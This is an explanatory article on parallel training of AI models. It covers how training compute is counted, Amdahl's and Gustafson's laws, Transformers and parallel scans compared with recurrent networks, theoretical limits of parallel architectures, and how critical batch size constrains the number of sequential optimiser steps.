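# Parallel Training, the Compute Cost of AI Capabilities, and Forecasts Made from Compute Trends

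## What does it mean to train an AI model in parallel?

Parallel training means training one AI model on many processors at the same time. The model is a neural network, a long mathematical function with adjustable numbers (its parameters, often billions of them), and training sets those numbers. A single processor would need centuries to train a large model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that the main training run of a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters used about 6 million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, which is almost 700 years on one chip. The team estimates that 4,096 chips can finish the run in about 90 days.

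Training in parallel reduces wall-clock time, the time between the start and end of the run, but the amount of calculation stays the same or grows a little. Some calculations have to wait for the results of others, and adding chips doesn't remove this sequential dependence. The share of the work that can be done in parallel therefore limits how large a model anyone can train in a few months. This limit also matters to forecasters, because many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend in the amount of calculation per model, and developers have kept that trend going largely by adding chips.

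### Inside a training run

A language model first learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining, which is usually the largest part of its training. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and guesses each token from those before it. A number called the loss measures how wrong the guesses are. The chips then compute the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and shift all the parameters slightly that way. Each such update is called an optimiser step, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of them.

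Each training step uses a small sample of the data, called a batch. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) treats the batch gradient as a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Because the examples in a batch do not depend on one another, a thousand chips can each compute gradients for a share of the batch, then add up the results before the model is updated. This method, called data parallelism, is the most common way to spread training across chips. OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* lists other methods, including putting different layers of the model on different chips and splitting a single matrix multiplication between chips.

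Three chains of sequential dependence run through this process.

- **Across steps.** A step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so it cannot begin early.
- **Across layers.** A network is a stack of layers, and each layer takes the output of the one below as its input. The gradient calculation then goes back through the stack in reverse order.
- **Across positions in a text.** In older recurrent networks, the calculation for the hundredth word needs the result for the ninety-ninth. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no such chain during training, because the whole text is already there.

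Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, argue that better hardware will not remove the need to run training steps in order, or the layers within each step. They propose larger batches and wider, shallower models to reduce the problem. They see little difficulty with the positions in a text. A Transformer can even split one sequence across several chips, though this requires some extra communication.

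### Counting the work

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into a model, however many chips shared them. For a Transformer there is a simple operation count:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model from Google DeepMind researchers, derives the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds 4 FLOP because it takes two matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find how the layer's own parameters should change and one to pass the gradient to the layer below.

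The rule leaves out attention, the operation in which a Transformer compares tokens with one another. Under the textbook's assumptions, attention adds T/8D of the work the rule counts, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model. At a width of about 8,000, attention takes more compute than everything else only when the text is longer than about 64,000 tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, the rule must include only the parameters active for a given token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this form of the rule and estimates the omitted attention at roughly 2% of the total. For the Swiss model, which has no such sub-networks, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The more detailed estimate by Hernández-Cano and colleagues is 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

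The same total can come from the hardware side:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × wall-clock time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into the calculations training needs. The rest is lost to delays such as waiting for data and passing messages between chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50% in its guide *Estimation*, though the *Beam* run reached only 21%. Outsiders usually have to guess this figure, so Epoch AI prefers the operation count when it has enough information for both methods. The two methods can closely agree. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI got 470 and 500 quadrillion FLOP.

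Setting the two expressions equal shows the effect of adding chips. In this example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text takes 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The price of €2 per chip-hour comes from *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an openly released language model, which assumes it for its own run.

| Chips | Utilisation | Training compute | Wall-clock time | Chip hours | Money |
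|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP | 17.0 days | 408,000 | €817,000 |
| 2,000 | 40% | 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.5 days | 408,000 | €817,000 |
| 2,000 | 36% | 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP | 9.5 days | 454,000 | €907,000 |

Doubling the number of chips halves the training time for the same total FLOP, provided utilisation stays constant. In practice, utilisation falls slightly as chips are added. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, gives timings for a 7-billion-parameter model at a fixed batch size. Going from 4 to 8 machines achieved 98.8% of the ideal speed-up, and going from 4 to 64 made training 13.96 times faster, compared with an ideal of 16.

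The table also separates three things that people mean by the "cost" of training. FLOP measure the amount of calculation. The money spent depends on chip hours, so it rises when utilisation falls, even though the FLOP stay the same. Time depends on how many chips work at once. In all, the *EngGPT2* run used 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and cost about €500,000. Pretraining took some 23 days on up to 512 chips. A later stage used about a twentieth as many chip hours but took 7 days, because it had only 64 chips.

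### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The worry that sequential work would limit the speed of large parallel machines predates modern AI by decades. In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl wrote in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were data-management "housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential. He thought special-purpose machines might halve that share but very probably could not cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

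His paper has no formula, but the argument now goes by the name of Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job's time on one processor is sequential, and n processors divide the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5% of the work is sequential, 100 processors give a speed-up of 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17, and 1,000 processors give 19.6. The speed-up can't exceed 20 with any number of processors, because the sequential 5% always takes the same amount of time.

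In 1988 Gustafson, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, answered with results from Sandia National Laboratories. Three physics programs there, with sequential fractions of 0.4 to 0.8%, had run between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula would allow a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200. The difference lay in the question. Amdahl's formula holds the problem fixed, whereas people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem, such as a finer grid or more time steps, and let it run for about as long as before. The parallel part then grows with the machine while the sequential part hardly changes. If s′ is the sequential share of the time on the *parallel* machine, the formula becomes

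scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′) × n

With s′ at 5% and 100 processors, the speedup is about 95. This is consistent with Amdahl's formula. One processor would need about 95 units of time for the enlarged job, and the sequential part, at 0.05 units, is now only about 0.05% of that. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 95.

Engineers still test training systems both with a fixed batch and with one that grows with the number of chips. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Amdahl's case by holding the batch at 16.8 million tokens while increasing the number of chips from 32 to 4,096, and they kept 80% of the ideal speed-up. If sequential work caused all of the loss, Amdahl's formula would put the sequential share at about 0.2% and the maximum speed at about 500 times the 32-chip speed. This estimate is rough, because communication between chips does not behave exactly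 like sequential work. In a separate test, they increased the batch in proportion to the number of chips, as Gustafson would have done.

Each training step must wait for the one before it, which sets a stricter minimum on training time. The 1.4-trillion-token run in the table has 350,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, and each step takes 4.2 seconds on 1,000 chips. If no cluster could finish a step in less than half a second, the run would take at least two days on any number of chips.

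### Scaling laws, and why AI training followed Gustafson

Gustafson's reply helps only if the bigger problem is worth solving. In AI, the reason to think so came from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error, or loss, to its size, data or training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of each of these when the others are not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. A model is compute-optimal if its N and D give the lowest loss for a given training compute. With ten times the compute, Kaplan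 and colleagues would have trained a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues, after training over 400 models, concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They checked this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget because it was trained on over four times as much text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the confidence intervals in the original fit. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this is optimal only for the loss at a fixed training budget. Developers often use far more tokens to get a small model that costs less to run; the Swiss model was trained on over 200 per parameter.

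Developers have mostly used larger clusters for larger training runs. Epoch AI finds that since 2018 the number of chips in the biggest runs has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and the runs have become longer. If developers had trained the same models on more chips, the runs would have become much shorter.

The extra work could also be done in parallel. Wider layers mean larger matrix multiplications, which can be split across chips, and more data can be processed in larger batches. The fits by Kaplan and colleagues imply that a billionfold increase in compute requires less than twice as many optimiser steps. That now looks optimistic. If data grows as fast as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, batches have to grow much faster to hold down the number of steps, and beyond a critical batch size, doubling the batch size no longer nearly halves the number of steps. Deeper models also have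 more layers to compute in sequence. AI training has followed Gustafson's law so far, but its sequential part may not stay small.

### The argument of 2018

The link between parallelism and forecasts goes back to two publications by OpenAI. One, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* from May 2018, better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, or roughly 10-fold a year. Faster chips explained part of this growth, but OpenAI argued that the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. By its account, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large ones used 10 to 100, and diminishing returns on data parallelism left little reason to use more. Then very large batches, faster connections between chips and methods such as automated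 search over network designs raised the limit on parallelism.

OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (December 2018) attributed the growth in training compute to two drivers, willingness to spend and the ability to parallelise training, and called the second harder to predict. In the accompanying paper, McCandlish and colleagues explained that a training run that cannot be spread across enough processors may take too long to be feasible, however much compute is available. They found that the most useful batch size tended to be larger for harder tasks, and differed by a factor of more than 10,000 between the Atari game Pong and the five-a-side version of the video game Dota 2. Extrapolating from the small models and games of 2018, OpenAI inferred that more capable models would tolerate more parallelism, so this limit would recede as the field advanced.

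OpenAI expected cost to limit parallelism eventually, and warned that past growth could not show how long the trend would last. But Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that human-level AI in the near term was plausible. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied that the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion.

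## Which model designs removed sequential dependence, and what was gained and lost?

Until 2017 the leading language models and translation systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and updates it at every token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and f is the same function at every position. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the network can turn all the tokens into vectors at once but has to compute the states one by one. The backward pass also has to go one position at a time, from last to first. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and extra chips don't help with a single text. They can process other texts in the batch, but long texts use more memory, so fewer fit.

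*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which removed the hidden state. Each layer gives every position a weighted average of vectors that the layer below computed for the other positions. The weights depend on how well the vectors match. No position has to wait for another in the same layer, so the chips can compute them all at the same time.

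The model also doesn't need its own earlier predictions during training, because the correct earlier tokens are already in the text. A mask sets the attention weights on later positions to zero so that the model can't use the tokens it is meant to predict. One pass over a 1,000-token text then gives about 1,000 predictions to learn from. A recurrent network can also train on the correct earlier tokens, but its hidden states aren't in the text, so it still has to compute them in order.

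Vaswani and colleagues compared the designs layer by layer. In the table, n is the length of the text, d is the width of the layer and k is the number of neighbouring positions that a convolutional layer combines. The entries show how each quantity grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Layer | Total operations | Sequential operations | Longest path between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n² × d | constant | constant |
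| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | constant | log n to base k |
| Attention to r neighbours only | r × n × d | constant | n/r |

The path length is the number of steps a signal takes to get from one position to another. Shorter paths make it easier to learn connections between distant words. Attention has the shortest paths and few sequential operations, but its total computation grows with the square of the text length because it compares every pair of positions. It needs less arithmetic than recurrence only when the number of tokens is smaller than the layer's width, which is the number of values representing each token. At a width of 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, and about 16 times as many for an 8,000-token document.

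The sentences in translation data were short, so the first Transformers gained on both counts. The smaller one trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. It scored 27.3 for English to German on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Google's recurrent system GNMT had scored 24.6 with about seven times the FLOP. The larger Transformer trained for 3.5 days and scored 28.4, using the same 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP as GNMT. These FLOP figures are chip time multiplied by an estimated speed, so the figure for a recurrent network includes time when its chips were idle. These runs were tiny by current standards; the Swiss model of 2025 used nearly 300,000 times as much compute as the larger Transformer.

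Besides training faster, Transformers made better use of long contexts than recurrent networks did. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, a widely used type of recurrent network, on the same data with the same context length. At equal parameter counts, the LSTMs did as well on tokens near the start of the context but worse on later ones. Faster chips would not have closed this gap, because the comparison ignores training time. The result is consistent with the difference in path length, but it doesn't prove that path length is the cause. Making the recurrent networks deeper may not help either, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which retrained older designs to find out where gains in training efficiency came from, found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size.

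### Linear recurrences and the parallel scan

Some recurrences don't have to run in order. Suppose each update only multiplies the state by a number and adds another:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Two such updates in a row merge into a single update of the same form, since a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂). A chip can therefore merge the third and fourth updates before anyone knows the state after the second. An algorithm called a parallel scan uses this to compute every state in a few rounds. Here is a scan over four positions, with a starting state of zero:

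| Position | Update to h | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2h + 1 | 2h + 1 | 2h + 1 |
| 2 | 3h + 1 | 6h + 4 | 6h + 4 |
| 3 | h + 4 | 3h + 5 | 6h + 8 |
| 4 | 2h + 3 | 2h + 11 | 12h + 19 |

In round 1, each position merges its update with the one just before it. In round 2, it merges the result with the result from two places back. Each entry in the last column then combines all the updates from the first through its own position, so starting from h = 0 gives the four states 1, 4, 8 and 19. Applying the updates in order gives the same numbers.

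Each further round doubles the distance covered, so a text of 2,048 tokens needs 11 rounds instead of 2,048 steps. But scanning takes more arithmetic than going in order. The scan above takes 15 operations instead of eight, because it makes five merges with two multiplications and one addition each.

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, use recurrences of this kind. Their state is a list of d numbers, and aₜ is a matrix that can depend on the current token but not on the previous state. Merging two updates requires multiplying two of these matrices, which takes about d³ operations. Mamba uses diagonal matrices, so each number in the state is updated independently of the others and a merge takes only about d operations.

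Parallel scans run slower on real chips than in theory. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, timed Mamba's scan on a single GPU and found that beyond about 1,000 tokens, the scan handled blocks of text one after another. A simple version of the paper's own scan took time proportional to the text's length once the GPU was near capacity. The programming library PyTorch also has no general-purpose parallel scan, so developers of models such as Mamba have had to write their own GPU code, according to the thesis *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026).

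### Solving nonlinear recurrences all at once

The merging trick fails for classical recurrent networks such as LSTMs. Their updates are nonlinear: they pass the state through curved functions, and merging two of them gives a longer formula instead of another update of the same form. Danieli and colleagues get around this by treating the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations. They solve it with Newton's method, which improves a guess repeatedly:

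1. Guess every state at once. ParaRNN starts with the state that each token would produce if no text came before it.
2. Replace the update at each position with a straight-line approximation around the guess.
3. Work out the corrections to the guesses. These follow a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can find them all.
4. Add the corrections and repeat until they are negligible.

The linear approximation is exact for Mamba, so one iteration is enough. The backward pass is linear in any recurrent network, so it also needs only one scan.

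Some of the same researchers had combined Newton's method with a scan in 2023, for image networks. Lim and colleagues then used the approach, under the name DEER, to train a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, on time series. Another group made the iterations cheaper by approximating the matrices with their diagonals. ParaRNN extended the method to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its GRU and LSTM needed only three iterations in all the tests, which for 2,048 tokens means about 33 rounds of scanning. The reported speed-up is up to 665-fold, but the baseline is a plain sequential version of the same network. The comparison with other designs is closer:

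| Model | Perplexity, 400 million parameters | Perplexity, 2.9 billion | Perplexity, 7 billion | Time per training step, 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.00 | 10.97 | 9.55 | 267 ms |
| GRU (ParaRNN) | 18.56 | 10.92 | 9.19 | 326 ms |
| LSTM (ParaRNN) | 18.40 | 10.87 | 9.16 | 400 ms |
| Mamba2 | 16.49 | 10.13 | 8.62 | 393 ms |

Perplexity is a form of the loss, so lower is better. The recurrent networks did worse than the Transformer at small sizes but overtook it as they grew, which seems to contradict Kaplan and colleagues. But unlike the LSTMs of 2020, these networks had layers that included a short convolution and other parts borrowed from Mamba. The Transformer also lacked these parts, and all the models trained on sequences of only 2,048 tokens, so the comparison doesn't establish that recurrence itself beats attention.

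The method also restricts the choice of network. To reduce the computation needed for the merges, Danieli and colleagues made the matrices inside the GRU and LSTM diagonal or nearly diagonal, as in Mamba, and relied on other layers to mix the components of the state. Three iterations also won't be enough for every design. In theory, Newton's method is guaranteed only to finish within as many iterations as there are tokens, and if it needed that many, it would be slower than processing the tokens in order.

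*Switching Linear Attention* (2026) introduces a nonlinear recurrence whose state is a matrix. An ordinary scan would have to store that matrix for every position, so the paper derives a version of Newton's method that works through the text in chunks. All the experiments, though, still ran the recurrence sequentially, on optimised GPU code.

### The parallelism tradeoff

The designs that train fastest may be unable to do some kinds of calculation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an answer. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in order. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially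 with the input's length. These gates can count their inputs, for instance to test whether at least half of them are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a Transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass, assuming that its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any real system uses. Intuitively, a longer text gives a Transformer more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. Replacing attention with Mamba's linear recurrence doesn't avoid this limit, because other researchers have proved that it also applies to linear state-space models.

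If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, no such Transformer can solve every system of linear equations exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any equally parallel design would have similar limits, and named this the parallelism tradeoff. Their theorem applies only to sufficiently large inputs, so a Transformer with enough layers might handle every case of practical size. They also suggested that the limit might help learning by narrowing the range of functions to search, though they had no evidence for this.

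Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that much of reasoning, planning and physical simulation is inherently serial, so more parallel computation alone will not be enough for progress. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, the class that extends TC⁰ by letting depth grow as a power of the logarithm of the input length. One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that changes step by step according to eight simple rules. Predicting a cell after N steps appears to require working through all the steps before it.

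The argument is weakest when applied to everyday tasks. Liu and colleagues liken school mathematics to evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is inherently serial if the circuit can grow without limit. But a network with dozens of layers could still perform the steps of a question with ten dependent steps. They acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most practical cases, or come close enough to be useful.

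Experiments on small networks are also hard to interpret. Danieli and colleagues tested single-layer models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Their GRU and LSTM scored 100%, while a Transformer scored 53% and Mamba2 51%, about the same as guessing. They concluded that nonlinear recurrence adds expressive power. But parity is in TC⁰, so the theorem can't explain the failures, and the cause must be the single layer or the training. Liu and colleagues' limit also applies to the GRU and LSTM if three Newton iterations are enough at every length, because the number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of the length, which makes the whole calculation parallel by Liu and colleagues' definition.

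### Do the conjectures still stand?

These limits rest on unproved conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal's result assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, and Liu and colleagues' result makes the stronger assumption that TC is smaller than P. Complexity theorists widely believe both, but they also widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026.

That refutation does not affect the parallelism argument. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a certain type of logical formula true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm is faster than that but still far slower than polynomial time. The tradeoff depends on whether problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms can also be solved in a few parallel steps, and a better algorithm for 3-SAT does not settle that.

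The two conjectures about TC⁰ and TC remain open despite the year's other results. P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, when the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote about it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow thinks the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and TC.

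There is some reason to trust the claim that TC is smaller than P more than the conjectures that were refuted, though it remains unproven. Gasarch regretted that the Exponential Time Hypothesis had no support like the Cook–Levin theorem, which shows that every problem in NP reduces to a single problem. The claim about TC does have this kind of support. Every problem in P reduces to evaluating a given circuit, so a fast parallel method for that task would give fast parallel methods for all of P.

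### Restoring the steps by writing them out

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers a single pass through the network, so it doesn't apply when a Transformer generates text and uses its own output as further input. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, and that pass can build on the tokens before it. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, therefore adds sequential computation. Liu and colleagues note that with enough steps, a Transformer can solve problems outside TC⁰.

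Running many short chains side by side cannot always replace running one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves that, for Transformers, matching one long chain of reasoning can take exponentially many short ones. Liu and colleagues point to similar evidence from practice. On four sets of mathematics problems, longer chains beat majority voting, in which a model makes several attempts and picks the most common answer, for the same total number of tokens. On a set of PhD-level science questions, voting levelled off while longer chains kept improving the score. In voting, however, no attempt can build on another's partial results, so parallel methods that share those results might do better.

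Long chains are slow to generate. Danieli and colleagues' recurrent models with about 1 billion parameters generated 35 to 37 tokens a second, so a chain of 10,000 tokens would take more than four minutes. Faster hardware can shorten each pass, but adding chips mostly allows more chains to run at once. Training on existing written reasoning avoids this delay because all the tokens are already known. Reinforcement learning does not avoid it, because the model has to generate its own chains before it can learn from them.

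## How far can larger batches replace sequential steps?

The Transformer removed one sequential chain, but optimiser steps still have to run in order. Larger batches can reduce the number of steps a run needs, because each step follows a better estimate of the gradient. McCandlish and colleagues worked out how many steps a larger batch saves and how much extra computation it requires.

### How much a single step can achieve

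Suppose a model has one parameter, the true slope of its loss is 1, and the slopes computed from single examples scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 10. One example is then almost useless for deciding which way to move the parameter. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the standard deviation by √B, so with 100 examples the typical error is 10/√100 = 1, as large as the slope. With 10,000 examples the error is 0.1, and a larger batch would hardly improve the step.

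To turn this into a training speed, McCandlish and colleagues approximated the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic curve. For a single parameter, let G be the true slope, H the curvature, σ² the variance of the slopes from single examples and ε the step size. The derivation has four steps:

1. The optimiser moves the parameter by ε times the estimated slope. On average this lowers the loss by εG², because the errors in the estimate average out.
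2. Curvature cancels part of the gain. This loss depends on the square of the move, so the errors do not average out, and it comes to ½ε²H(G² + σ²/B).
3. The step size with the largest net gain is ε = (1/H) / (1 + (σ²/G²)/B). A noisier gradient calls for a smaller step.
4. Putting this step size back into the first two expressions gives the best expected progress:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

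A noiseless gradient would give the maximum progress per step, G²/2H. The gradient noise scale is σ²/G², which is 100 in the example. A batch of 10 achieves 9% of the maximum, a batch of 100 achieves 50%, and a batch of 1,000 achieves 91%. Doubling a batch of 10 therefore nearly doubles the progress per step, while doubling a batch of 1,000 increases it by about 5%.

A real model has billions of parameters, so G becomes a vector, H a matrix of curvatures (the Hessian) and σ² a matrix Σ that describes how the gradients of single examples vary. The full noise scale is

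tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is still noise divided by signal, but with more weight on the directions in which the loss curves sharply. The Hessian is expensive to compute for a large network, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly used a simplified noise scale:

tr(Σ) / |G|²

This is the total variance of the gradient's components divided by the gradient's squared length. The two forms are equal if the loss has the same curvature in every direction.

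The simplified form takes almost no extra computation to measure in data-parallel training. Noise increases the expected squared length of a gradient to |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so the effect is larger in small batches. Each chip computes a gradient from its share of the batch, and the chips then average these gradients. Measuring the squared lengths before and after averaging gives two equations, which can be solved for |G|² and tr(Σ). In the one-parameter example, shares of 10 examples would give an average squared slope of 11, and a full batch of 100 would give 2.

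### The trade-off over a whole run

By the formula for progress, matching one noiseless step takes (1 + noise scale / B) ordinary steps, and these use (B + noise scale) examples. Adding this up over a run with a fixed batch size gives

S = Smin + Emin/B and E = Emin + B × Smin

Here S is the number of steps and E the number of examples needed to reach a chosen loss. Smin is the number of steps with extremely large batches, and Emin is the number of examples with extremely small ones. Eliminating B gives the trade-off curve:

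(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as Emin/Smin, the minimum amount of training data divided by the minimum number of steps. In theory, it equals the noise scale averaged over the run. Training at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum data.

For a given model, compute is proportional to the number of examples processed. If the number of chips grows with the batch size, each step takes about the same time, so wall-clock time is proportional to the number of steps. The table shows the effect of repeatedly doubling the batch size under these assumptions.

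| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Steps ÷ minimum | Compute ÷ minimum | Time saved by the last doubling | Compute added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 | – | – |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 17% | 67% |
| 8 | 1.125 | 9 | 10% | 80% |

The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section trains in 17 days on 1,000 chips, using 350,000 steps of 4 million tokens. If 4 million tokens is its critical batch size, doubling both the batch and the chips would cut the run to 262,500 steps, or 12.8 days. Reaching the same loss would then take 2.1 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, and at €2 per chip-hour the cost would rise from €817,000 to about €1.2 million. Even an unlimited number of chips could not bring the run below 175,000 steps, which would take 8.5 days at the same 4.2 seconds each.

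### Tests from digit recognition to Dota 2

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, some in several versions. For each task, they trained models at many batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate (the step size) at each one. They counted the steps and examples each run needed to reach several levels of performance, then fitted the curve to find the critical batch size. They compared that batch size with the simplified noise scale from a single well-tuned run.

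| Task | Critical batch size early in training | Critical batch size, average | Simplified noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 50 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Compressing and rebuilding house-number images (autoencoder) | 10 | 40 | 2 |
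| The same, with added randomness (variational autoencoder) | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari games | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | not measured | over 8,000,000 | 24,000,000 |

The curve fitted most tasks well, though a few Atari games departed from it at very small batch sizes. The critical batch size ranged from 40 images for the autoencoder to 3 million game frames for one-against-one Dota. These numbers are only roughly comparable, because an image, a token and a game frame carry different amounts of information. The figure for five-against-five Dota is weaker evidence than the others, because McCandlish and colleagues lacked the resources to measure that curve and instead used the batch size of the team that trained the Dota system as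 a lower bound.

"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" concluded that the simplified noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude. Some errors in the paper's table are larger than that, as the noise scale was 20 times too small for both autoencoders. It was eight times too large for the house-number classifier. The noise scale is therefore a rough guide, but it is still informative because the critical batch size varies by a factor of 75,000.

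Both the critical batch size and the noise scale usually grew during training, often by a factor of ten or more. As the loss nears its minimum, the gradient shrinks, and if the noise stays about the same, the ratio of noise to gradient rises. OpenAI's intuitive explanation was that an image classifier first learns edges and textures, which a few pictures are enough to show. Later it learns whole objects, which vary much more, so it can learn from many more pictures at once. In tests, LSTMs of different sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss. Larger models reached higher noise scales because they reached lower losses.

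If the noise scale grows during training, it may be more efficient to start with small batches and enlarge them during the run. For the house-number task, the theory predicted an efficiency gain of only about 4%, although the measured gains were sometimes larger. A badly tuned run can give a misleading noise scale. When McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its value, the measured noise scale rose about sixteenfold.

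### How much the limit varies

While OpenAI was doing this work, Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google Brain measured the effect of batch size without assuming any theory of noise. For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), they trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a model, a data set and a training algorithm. The data sets ranged from 45,000 images to nearly 26 billion sentences. They counted the steps each model needed to reach a target error on data outside its training set. They searched again for the best learning rate and other training settings at every batch size, usually with 100 trials. Earlier studies had often tuned these settings at one batch size and adjusted them by a simple rule for the rest, which favoured batch sizes close to the tuned one.

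On every workload, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps, then reduced it by less, and eventually didn't reduce it at all. This agrees with the curve of McCandlish and colleagues, on which doubling the batch size from a sixteenth to an eighth of the critical batch size cuts the steps by 47%, which is hard to distinguish from 50% in a noisy experiment.

Depending on the workload, doubling the batch size stopped halving the number of steps at anywhere from 16 to 8,192 examples, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 500 to 65,000. Some models could use much larger batches than others on the same data. For example, a Transformer could use larger batches than an LSTM. Changing the data set usually mattered less than changing the model, and larger data sets did not consistently allow larger batches.

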